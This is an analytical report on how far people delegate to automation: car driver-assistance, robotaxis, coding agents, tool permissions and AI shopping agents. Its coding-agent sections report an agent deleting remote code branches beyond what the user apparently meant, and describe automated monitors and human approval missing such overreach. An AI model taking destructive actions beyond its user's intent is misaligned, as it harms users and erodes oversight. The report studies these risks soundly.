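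Surveys of regular users agree with the recordings. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 200 users of each of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three said they were more likely to eat, text or do other things unrelated to driving when the system was on.

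These drivers report giving the car more autonomy than its maker allows. Their answers don't contradict the AAA results, though, because people who regularly use driver assistance are not typical drivers and may never have feared self-driving cars.

The differences between the three systems suggest that design matters. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements show them clapping along to a song, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). Autopilot and ProPILOT require hands on the wheel nearly all the time. But the owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were mostly men, but ProPILOT owners were about evenly split between men and women.

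IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* provides further evidence about design. Drivers whose systems let them make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off were 40% to 48% less likely than other drivers to say they would take their hands off the wheel.

Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, although some users had confused this with a brief suspension. Both systems do this when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. The vast majority of drivers who had received attention reminders found them helpful and said they felt safer with them.

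### Does a first ride change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more positive about it than people who haven't. The 2024 figures below are from JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024):

| Survey | What it measured | Have ridden | Have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
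| JD Power, 2024 | Confident in a self-driving vehicle | 76% | 20% |

All three surveys polled riders only after they had ridden, so they can't measure whether riding changed anyone's mind. Riding may make people more comfortable, which is the explanation robotaxi companies would prefer, but it is equally possible that the people who ride were already comfortable.

Batur and Pendyala's survey can be used to check whether the second explanation could be enough by itself. About 25% of the adults surveyed were comfortable riding alone. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 20% of the comfortable adults would have taken a ride, compared with 2.6% of everyone else, so comfortable adults would be about eight times as likely to ride.

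Other groups in the survey differ by as much. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college or an associate degree, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those aged 65 or over. The whole gap could therefore exist because people who were already willing to ride did so first.

Now suppose the opposite, that riders started out no more comfortable than anyone else and riding caused the whole difference. Riding would then have raised comfort among riders from 21% to 72%. But only 7% of adults have ridden, so the national figure would have risen by less than 4 points. The flat national surveys therefore don't rule out a strong effect of riding.

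Both views are probably partly right. Riders in the JD Power study rated the experience 8.53 out of 10, so most people who try it evidently like it, and at least some of them were probably nervous beforehand. A proper test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and compare them afterwards with people who got no offer.

The Volvo trials come closer to that, since they followed the same drivers for a month. Most of them handed over more as they got used to the system. But these were volunteers who stayed in the driver's seat, and their behavior changed, not necessarily what they would have told a pollster. AAA's 2016 survey has the same weakness as the robotaxi surveys. Automotive Fleet reports that it found drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were on average 75% more likely to trust the technology, but people who already trusted it may have been more likely to buy those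 cars.

Three in four Americans want to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and in Batur and Pendyala's survey people who had ridden in one were just as likely as others to want this. But Waymo's passengers can't drive the car, so many riders have accepted less control than they say they want.

Comparing cities has similar problems. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in cities where Waymo operates are more accepting of autonomous vehicles than people elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day may reassure them, but Waymo also has reason to launch first where people are young, well paid and fond of technology.

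Some people remain uncomfortable with robotaxis even when they operate on local streets. In 2023, JD Power found that only 27% of people in San Francisco and Phoenix who hadn't taken a robotaxi were comfortable sharing the road with them, as Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant quoted by Mass Transit, thinks some of the opposition may come from distrust of large corporations or a dislike of AI, and says it is understandable that people are alarmed about lost jobs. Someone who objects to Waymo because it threatens taxi drivers' jobs might have no worries about how well it drives.

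## How much freedom do people give AI agents at work?

Coding agents, like lane-centring in cars, do most of the work while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. In surveys, most developers say they keep agents under close control. Judging by usage logs, a person is usually involved but approves nearly everything.

### What developers say

In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

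It is unclear whether the 63% who rarely or never let agents run on autopilot are a share of everyone surveyed or only of people who use agents. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) describes the figure as a share of respondents. If respondents include the 41% who don't use agents, those non-users may make up most of the 63%. Agent users who rarely or never allow autopilot would then be only 22% of the sample, or 37% of agent users. The other 63% of agent users would allow it at least sometimes.

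The growth in use is also uncertain. Our World in Data notes that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual survey, which is promoted mainly through the site's own channels, so they aren't a random sample of developers. The 2025 figures come from that survey, while the 2026 figures come from a separate, shorter one. Between the two, the share of respondents who used no AI tools rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who used agents nearly doubled. Both changes would be surprising among the same kind of people, so the surveys probably reached different groups. If the surveys are comparable, more people started using agents than had planned to, since 17% of respondents in 2025 planned to start and the share of users then rose by 28 percentage points.

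Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* covers 1,053 responses from May and June 2026. Notion, which makes workplace software, ran the survey with the cloud company Vercel and the investment firm Amplify Partners. Among respondents using agents, 10% gave them read-only access, 65% let them change data with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* puts the share of teams whose agents can change data at 89%, up from 52% a year earlier.

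These respondents are probably keener on agents than most developers, since 23% were founders or chief technology officers and 19% were AI engineers. They were also asked about "your agents", which could mean agents they build for customers as well as agents that write their code. Most (56%) expected agents to buy things without approval within five years, though this prediction doesn't show what they themselves would allow.

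### What the logs show

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, full auto-approve rose from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among the most experienced. This is compatible with the Stack Overflow survey. If 37% of users allowed autopilot and everyone had the same number of sessions, autopilot would account for 37% of sessions if those users always used it, and about 18% if they used it half the time.

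Anthropic attributes the rise with experience to steadily growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may have been changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stayed even if nobody's attitude changed.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, which suggests that they were still watching. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions were mainly meant to get the work done properly, so they are weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous action in time.

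More detailed figures followed in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They count different things, so they can't be added together or compared directly:

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to approve a single action | Users approved 97% |
| Plans that Claude presented for approval | Users approved 61% |
| Interactive sessions | 25% started with permission checks off |
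| Users | 62% had turned checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
| Active users of the command-line version | 49.5% had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance |

Many of the rules people set to approve actions in advance are very broad. Some approve every shell command, a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to wiping a disk. Others approve any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same. Between about 24% and 48% of active command-line users had such a rule, depending on how Anthropic's percentages are interpreted. These people may still see requests for other actions and think they are approving what the agent does, even though they have already approved the most powerful thing it can do.

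The surveys and the logs appear to match. A quarter of the engineers in Notion's survey gave agents full autonomy, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with the checks off. The gap between what people say and what they do is larger among those who say they keep a human in the loop. They probably do, but a human who approves 97% of requests may provide much less oversight than the phrase suggests.

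No survey in the evidence here compares how much freedom Claude Code users say they want to give it with how much their own logs show they give it, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Why do people check plans but not steps?

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. One reason is that there are far more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns (a turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops) with around ten actions in each, or about 40 actions in total. Many actions, such as reading a file, need no approval, but a developer who runs several sessions a day could still face dozens of requests.

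Users also care more about what the agent builds than how it builds it. In the same study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Rejecting a bad plan early saves work, while rejecting a step delays a job the user has already agreed to.

Experts let the agent do more on its own than novices do. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts may trust the agent more, but they also give it more precise instructions, which leave less reason to stop and check.

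Users can approve almost every action and still be careful. If 99% of the requested actions are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't prove that they are alert to danger.

A sensible plan can include a destructive step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent found branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The plan sounded reasonable, so a reviewer would have had to read the command itself to spot the problem.

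### How often do people catch a dangerous step?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

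Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic had built to replace manual approval, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. The other 110 commands got past both.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many. The evidence for fatigue is weaker if the vendor didn't randomize when the dangerous commands appeared, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

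The 13.6% figure may be too low for developers working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people usually take more care when they know someone is assessing them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wants customers to be comfortable leaving it to work for hours. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain, but an independent test would be more convincing.

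Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in general, because they leave out sessions that weren't flagged. Users also chose which mode to work in, and if they chose manual approval for their riskiest projects, the comparison would make manual approval look worse than it is.

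The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The testers' results suggest that few people review actions that carefully, at least when the code isn't their own.

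### What changed when automated review became the default?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In auto mode, a second AI system checks Claude's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

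Users who had already picked a different default might see one message asking whether they wanted to switch, and nothing changed for those who had fixed their setting. Large companies on enterprise plans still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same individual and team plans, which would extend it well beyond programmers.

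A user who never changes the settings has moved between two of the four levels of autonomy, from "act after approval" to "act within set limits". Anthropic sets most of those limits, so the user has delegated supervision as well as the work itself, perhaps without deciding to delegate either.

People no longer have to change a setting to let Claude Code work unattended, so a jump in unattended work after August 14 would be weak evidence of their attitudes. The share of people who switch back to manual approval would be more informative, although some who dislike auto mode would leave it on out of inertia.

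Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. These people chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Other companies' products also largely determine how much freedom their users give agents. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's web browser, Comet, continues on its own once the user has started it. Two people with the same attitude to risk would appear to give agents different amounts of freedom if one used ChatGPT Agent and the other used Comet.

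### How many people use agents at all?

Claude Code's logs cover people who have already chosen a coding agent. Data from OpenAI put such users in proportion. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted how many active users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, had used Codex in the previous 28 days. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. Their figures run to June 2026:

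| Type of user | Used Codex | Codex's share of AI output | Codex users who ran several agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% | 36% |
| Accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% | 33% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% | 89% |

Output here means the amount of text and code the two products generated, and the last column covers a single week. A small minority of users accounts for much of the output, so statistics based on volume can make agents look far more popular than they are. Among engineers on organisational accounts, Codex produced 88% of total output but only 27% of the average engineer's output.

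These figures slightly understate the use of agents, because ChatGPT can also take actions. About 22% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, compared with 60% for Codex. The figures also don't show how often users approved Codex's actions, so they measure how many people use an agent but not how much freedom they give it.

People who use Codex have been giving it longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated the task times from a small sample of accounts, so the size of the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

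Perplexity's data cover a wider range of work. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the first large field study of a general-purpose agent and uses records from Comet. *AI Agent Adoption Study*, a summary of the paper, reports that productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent and that 28% of adopters worked in digital technology. Over time, users moved from travel and entertainment towards more demanding topics.

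*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a later study by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, compared sessions in which people had typed almost the same first request into Perplexity's search tool and into its agent, Computer. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session and the search tool for 33 seconds. Matching the requests makes it less likely that the difference comes from people giving the agent harder tasks. But the difference mostly reflects how the two products work, since users can't make the search tool spend half an hour on a question.

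### What do agents have permission to do?

Another way to measure delegation is to look at which tools people give their agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, used a language model to sort them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it, and tools that act on the world, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

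Data on how much freedom people give agents often show what an agent could do rather than what it did. A download shows only that someone installed a package of tools, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool in the package. A developer who installs a browser package so that an agent can read web pages also adds to the count for tools that click and type. Automated systems may reinstall the same package each time they start, so a few heavy users can add many downloads. Stein also had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages.

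Most of the action tools are for work of medium importance, and software development accounts for 90% of package downloads. Payments are an exception, and the number of packages that could make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This shows that developers expect demand for such tools, but not that people are using them.

Anthropic's February study is more reassuring because it covers individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Of the tool calls sampled, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. An estimated 0.8% were irreversible, which is compatible with Stein's 65% because most changes to a file are easy to undo.

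At most 73% of the calls had a human involved, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The evidence from Claude Code also suggests that a person can count as involved without reading what they approve. The percentages don't show how many of the irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of calls, had a human involved. In principle, anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 27% of calls with no human involved.

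Humans appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring the hardest work. Whatever the reason, people could easily say in a survey that they would supervise an agent more closely on a difficult job when in practice they supervise it less.

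### Could agents already handle more freedom than people give them?

Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If that is right, delegation could increase quickly even if the technology doesn't improve.

Anthropic's first piece of evidence is how long Claude Code works before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was steady even as new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. But the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Most turns are probably short because most requests are small, such as moving a button.

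The second is a comparison with tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while in actual use all but a tiny fraction of turns last 45 minutes at most. This gap may overstate how much ability goes unused, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might finish the same task in half an hour. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate was also for a 50% success rate, and a developer who can't accept half the jobs failing has good reason to hand over smaller ones.

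From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that staff gave the agent more freedom as it got better, but not that they were giving it too little, which an overhang would require.

OpenAI's figures are stronger evidence. Nearly all OpenAI staff use Codex, compared with about one in six users at other organisations. As Johnston and colleagues point out, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways if adoption depended only on what the model can do. Something else must be holding the others back. The researchers suggest access to the right files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and whether anyone is available to review the results.

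Caution about delegating may be only a small part of this. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like, know the product well, and often do work that suits it, so other workplaces might not benefit from copying them. More output also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. A better test would be to encourage and train randomly chosen teams to hand over larger tasks, then compare the value of their finished work, minus the cost of mistakes, with that of other teams.

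Still, habits changed quickly in OpenAI's less technical departments. In January 2026, staff in areas such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. Meanwhile, the company was training staff and encouraging everyone to use Codex, and the tools were improving, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from employees becoming more willing to delegate.

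## Do people let AI agents spend their money?

Shopping agents are a better test than coding agents of whether people will delegate consequential actions, because a shopper may struggle to get money back from an unfamiliar seller, while a developer can usually undo an agent's changes to a file. In one survey, 38% of American shoppers said they had bought something inside ChatGPT, yet agents placed only about one in every 6,000 orders during the 2026 holiday sales.

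### Which steps does the agent take over?

Buying something online involves searching, choosing a product, filling a basket, supplying payment details and confirming the order. An agent could do all of this, but both of OpenAI's main shopping products leave the confirmation to the shopper. Instant Checkout let people buy inside ChatGPT from September 2025. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November 2026 and lets OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, buy things on other companies' websites.

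| Step | Instant Checkout | Dots with ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Search | ChatGPT | The agent |
| Choice | The shopper | The agent can choose; the shopper reviews |
| Basket | None, as each order had one item | The agent |
| Payment details | ChatGPT passed them to the shop | The agent pays with a substitute card number |
| Confirmation | The shopper | The shopper |

Amazon's chatbot, Rufus, can buy an item automatically when the price reaches a level the shopper has set, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The shopper approves the purchase in advance, as an investor does with a stop-loss order.

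### What did Instant Checkout test?

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how someone who asked for running shoes under $100 got a list of products, tapped "Buy" on one, checked the order, shipping and payment details, and paid without leaving the chat. The payment token, a code that stood in for the card, worked only at that merchant and for the amount of that purchase. OpenAI promised that users would "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken".

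With Instant Checkout, shoppers still chose what to buy and approved the payment, much as they would on the shop's own website, so it mainly tested whether people wanted to buy things inside a chatbot. Someone happy to let an agent do all their shopping could have found it pointless because it left them most of the work.

OpenAI launched the feature in the US with sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace, and said that over a million merchants using Shopify's software would follow. OpenAI removed it on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester. Three weeks later, the company said the first version had lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference*, a guide for developers, recommends sending shoppers to the merchant's site but still offers a few marketplaces a trial version of payment inside ChatGPT.

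### Why did so few people buy?

Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that people were researching products in ChatGPT but buying them elsewhere. They may not have wanted to pay in a chatbot, or the products they wanted may not have been for sale there.

Few shops sold through chatbots, so low total sales reveal little about demand. Shopify's president said in March that only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools, although its software could connect them to ChatGPT and two rival chatbots. But a lack of sellers can't explain Etsy's results. Etsy had millions of items available through Instant Checkout, yet a spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company had not seen a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026).

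Missing features may have put off Etsy's shoppers. Instant Checkout had no data on what was in stock, and a retail executive told Modern Retail that it also needed coupons, loyalty schemes and collection from stores. People also couldn't combine several items in one order. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said customers feared they would receive five boxes when they wanted one. People who stayed away for these reasons might use a better version, so their absence is weak evidence of a lasting dislike of letting AI agents buy for them.

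Walmart has the most useful comparison. Danker said that products sold inside ChatGPT had a third of the conversion rate of those that required shoppers to click through to Walmart's website. Both groups of shoppers had found a Walmart product through ChatGPT, so a general lack of interest in AI shopping is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Walmart didn't assign products to the two checkouts at random, so the ones sold in the chat may have been harder to sell anyway.

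Even if the checkout caused the whole difference, that would show where people prefer to pay, not whether they want to delegate, because they had to approve the purchase either way.

Some in the industry blame a lack of trust. Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, the marketing software company that owns Search Engine Land, says shoppers still default to familiar checkouts such as Apple Pay. Expedia's Clayton Nelson says travellers want to book with a brand they trust. But retailers also have a commercial reason to keep checkout for themselves. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research company Circana, points out that when customers buy through someone else's app, the shop loses the chance to show them other products. Instant Checkout could therefore have struggled with retailers even if shoppers had liked it.

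### How many of the willing bought anything?

Shortly after OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, the delivery and warehousing company Radial published two surveys of 1,000 consumers each. CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026) reports that 58% were open to placing an order through an AI assistant but only 6% had done so, a stated-actual gap of −52 percentage points. Even if everyone who had ordered this way was also open to it, about nine in ten of those open to it had not done it.

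Much of this gap could come from a lack of opportunity. Suppose only 20% of consumers had ever seen something they wanted that an AI assistant could order, and 58% of that group were open to ordering this way. If all the orders came from that group, then 30% of it had ordered, and the gap would shrink to −28 points. The 20% is invented, but the true figure may well have been low because so few shops took part. "Open to" also sets no deadline, so some of the 58% may not have ordered yet.

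Most of the 58% probably didn't have unsupervised shopping in mind. When asked how much autonomy they would give an agent, 34% of consumers said they would let it act only with approval at each step, 23% wanted only suggestions, and 21% didn't want AI to act for them at all. The remaining 22% may have accepted more autonomy, a share close to the one in four US adults who would let AI make a routine purchase without asking. Majorities also wanted two-factor authentication for every transaction and the right to cancel without penalty.

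### Did 38% of shoppers really buy inside ChatGPT?

HomePage News reports a far higher figure from Omnisend's early 2026 survey, in which 38% of US consumers said they had completed a purchase directly within ChatGPT. That share of all US adults would be about 100 million people. If so many had used Instant Checkout within months of its launch, Etsy would surely have noticed the extra orders, and OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw it. Radial's 6% covers orders through any AI assistant, so it should be higher than Omnisend's figure if both samples represented the public and respondents understood the question in the same way.

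Omnisend's respondents probably included people who found a product in ChatGPT, followed a link and paid on the shop's website. Some may have counted buying a ChatGPT subscription. Online panelists' enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference by itself.

EY, a consulting and accounting firm, asked about actions without human intervention, which should exclude purchases the user confirmed. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* draws on a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries. In the previous six months, 14% of Australians and 10% of New Zealanders said they had used AI that acted on their behalf in this way, compared with 16% across all the countries. They gave these examples:

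| What AI did without intervention | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Refilled shopping carts and made purchases | 10% | 7% |
| Bought products through an agent | 7% | 5% |
| Managed finances and carried out banking tasks | 7% | 6% |
| Drove a vehicle or taxi | 6% | 3% |

The most common example, refilling a shopping cart, sounds a lot like a scheduled repeat order for coffee or nappies. Banking without intervention could easily mean autopay. In EY's survey, 11% of respondents globally reported banking this way, while 1% of US adults told Consumer Reports they had ever used an AI agent in a financial service.

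The driving figures also look high. EY's global figure is 9% over six months, but in Pew's survey only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car, even though Waymo operates in the US. Some of EY's respondents may have been thinking of driver assistance. EY's survey probably shows that people are comfortable with automation in daily life, but it doesn't show how many had let an AI agent choose something and pay for it.

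EY argues that people's behavior is a better guide to adoption than what they say. That may be right, but its evidence of behavior also comes from people's answers to a poll.

### What did agents buy in the 2026 holiday season?

Transaction records from late 2026 are much better evidence because more capable agents were on sale by then. Meta launched its Muse agent in September, and OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). Dots can make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

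The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Landymore (2026) compares this with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days in 2025 (*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Agents therefore accounted for about $1 in every $2,000, or less if Stripe's total grew after 2025. Stripe doesn't process every agent's payments, but $20 million is tiny beside the $15.6 billion that Adobe estimates Americans spent online on Cyber Monday alone (Revell, 2026, *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B*).

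*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150. The two figures are roughly consistent, because agents' orders are larger than average. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which uses records from the fraud-prevention company's network of shops, gives an average of $218 for an agent's order and $98 for a direct purchase. At those averages, one order in 6,150 would be about $1 in every $2,800 spent.

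Companies report large growth in agent purchases, but their figures don't show how common these purchases are. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agents' spending through Stripe reached 115 times its level on September 1, equivalent to more than $1 billion a year. $20 million over four days is $5 million a day, so spending on September 1 must have been only around $40,000 to $50,000. Shopify reported growth of just 3.3 times since the previous Black Friday and gave no dollar figure, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026). The multiples differ so much that the companies were probably counting different things.

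Many more people take shopping advice from AI than let it pay for their purchases. Manic reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, and The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five began their shopping that week with AI. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

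Even 23% is high compared with the records. If that 23% had let agents place 1% of their orders, and they shopped as often as everyone else, agents would have placed about one order in 435, which is 14 times the share Manic reports.

People who used agents bought expensive items as well as cheap ones. Over the three months to the end of November, 26% of agents' orders on Forter's network were under $50, while 28% were above $200. Travel orders averaged $509. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* that some purchases through Stripe topped $10,000. In the surveys, by contrast, few people said they would let AI spend $100 or more without approval. But Forter doesn't record how many orders the shopper approved, and approving a $500 flight an agent found is not much riskier than booking it yourself.

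It is too early to say whether these shoppers will keep using agents. Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, said the technology was three months old and that people who use it seem to be coming back. Over the sales weekend, 41% of people using agents through Stripe were first-time users, so most had used one before. That figure doesn't show how many earlier users had stopped.

### How many people with an agent let it pay?

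*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 21. Muse is free, so signing up may show only curiosity. Someone could use it for months to plan meals or answer email without giving it a payment card.

A rough calculation suggests that only a small minority of users let Muse pay during the holiday sales. At $218 each, Stripe's $20 million would be about 92,000 orders. Muse placed 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network that week. If that share held across all agents' orders, and Stripe's orders were only a tenth of them, Muse would have placed about 490,000. Even if each came from a different person, that would be less than 5% of the 10 million accounts. More people may have let Muse pay in other weeks, but the number of accounts had probably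 grown too.

The number of people who can use Dots has also grown faster than the number who can pay through the Wallet. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on December 2 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). The Wallet had launched less than three weeks earlier for US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*), so the people eligible for the Wallet were a very small part of its audience.

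In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Wallet also requires the user to approve every payment. Once a card is saved, the user checks the item, the price and the card to be charged, then confirms each order with Face ID or something similar. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Users keep their card's usual protection if, for example, an item arrives broken.

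Wallet meets several of the demands people made in Radial's surveys, including approval and a security check each time. But agents still act only after approval, so even wide use of Wallet wouldn't show that people are willing to let them spend without asking.

OpenAI plans to later let users approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) described similar plans in June, with restrictions on which merchants an agent may use. The limits people choose would be much better evidence of how far they trust an agent than the number of accounts, but OpenAI and Meta do not appear to have published data on those limits.

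### Shops that turn agents away

Some people who want an agent to buy for them can't use it where they shop. Amazon blocks outside agents while building its own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The television shopping company QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. United Airlines has said it will stop agents from booking tickets, and Constantin reports that the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking agents too.

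Amazon matters most because so many people finish their shopping there. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) also reports that more than half of the people who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy there.

Amazon's ban probably isn't the main reason for the low numbers, though. If outside agents can reach only the 40% of purchases made outside Amazon, and people would use them just as often on Amazon, lifting the ban would multiply agents' share of orders by about 2.5, from one in 6,150 to about one in 2,500.

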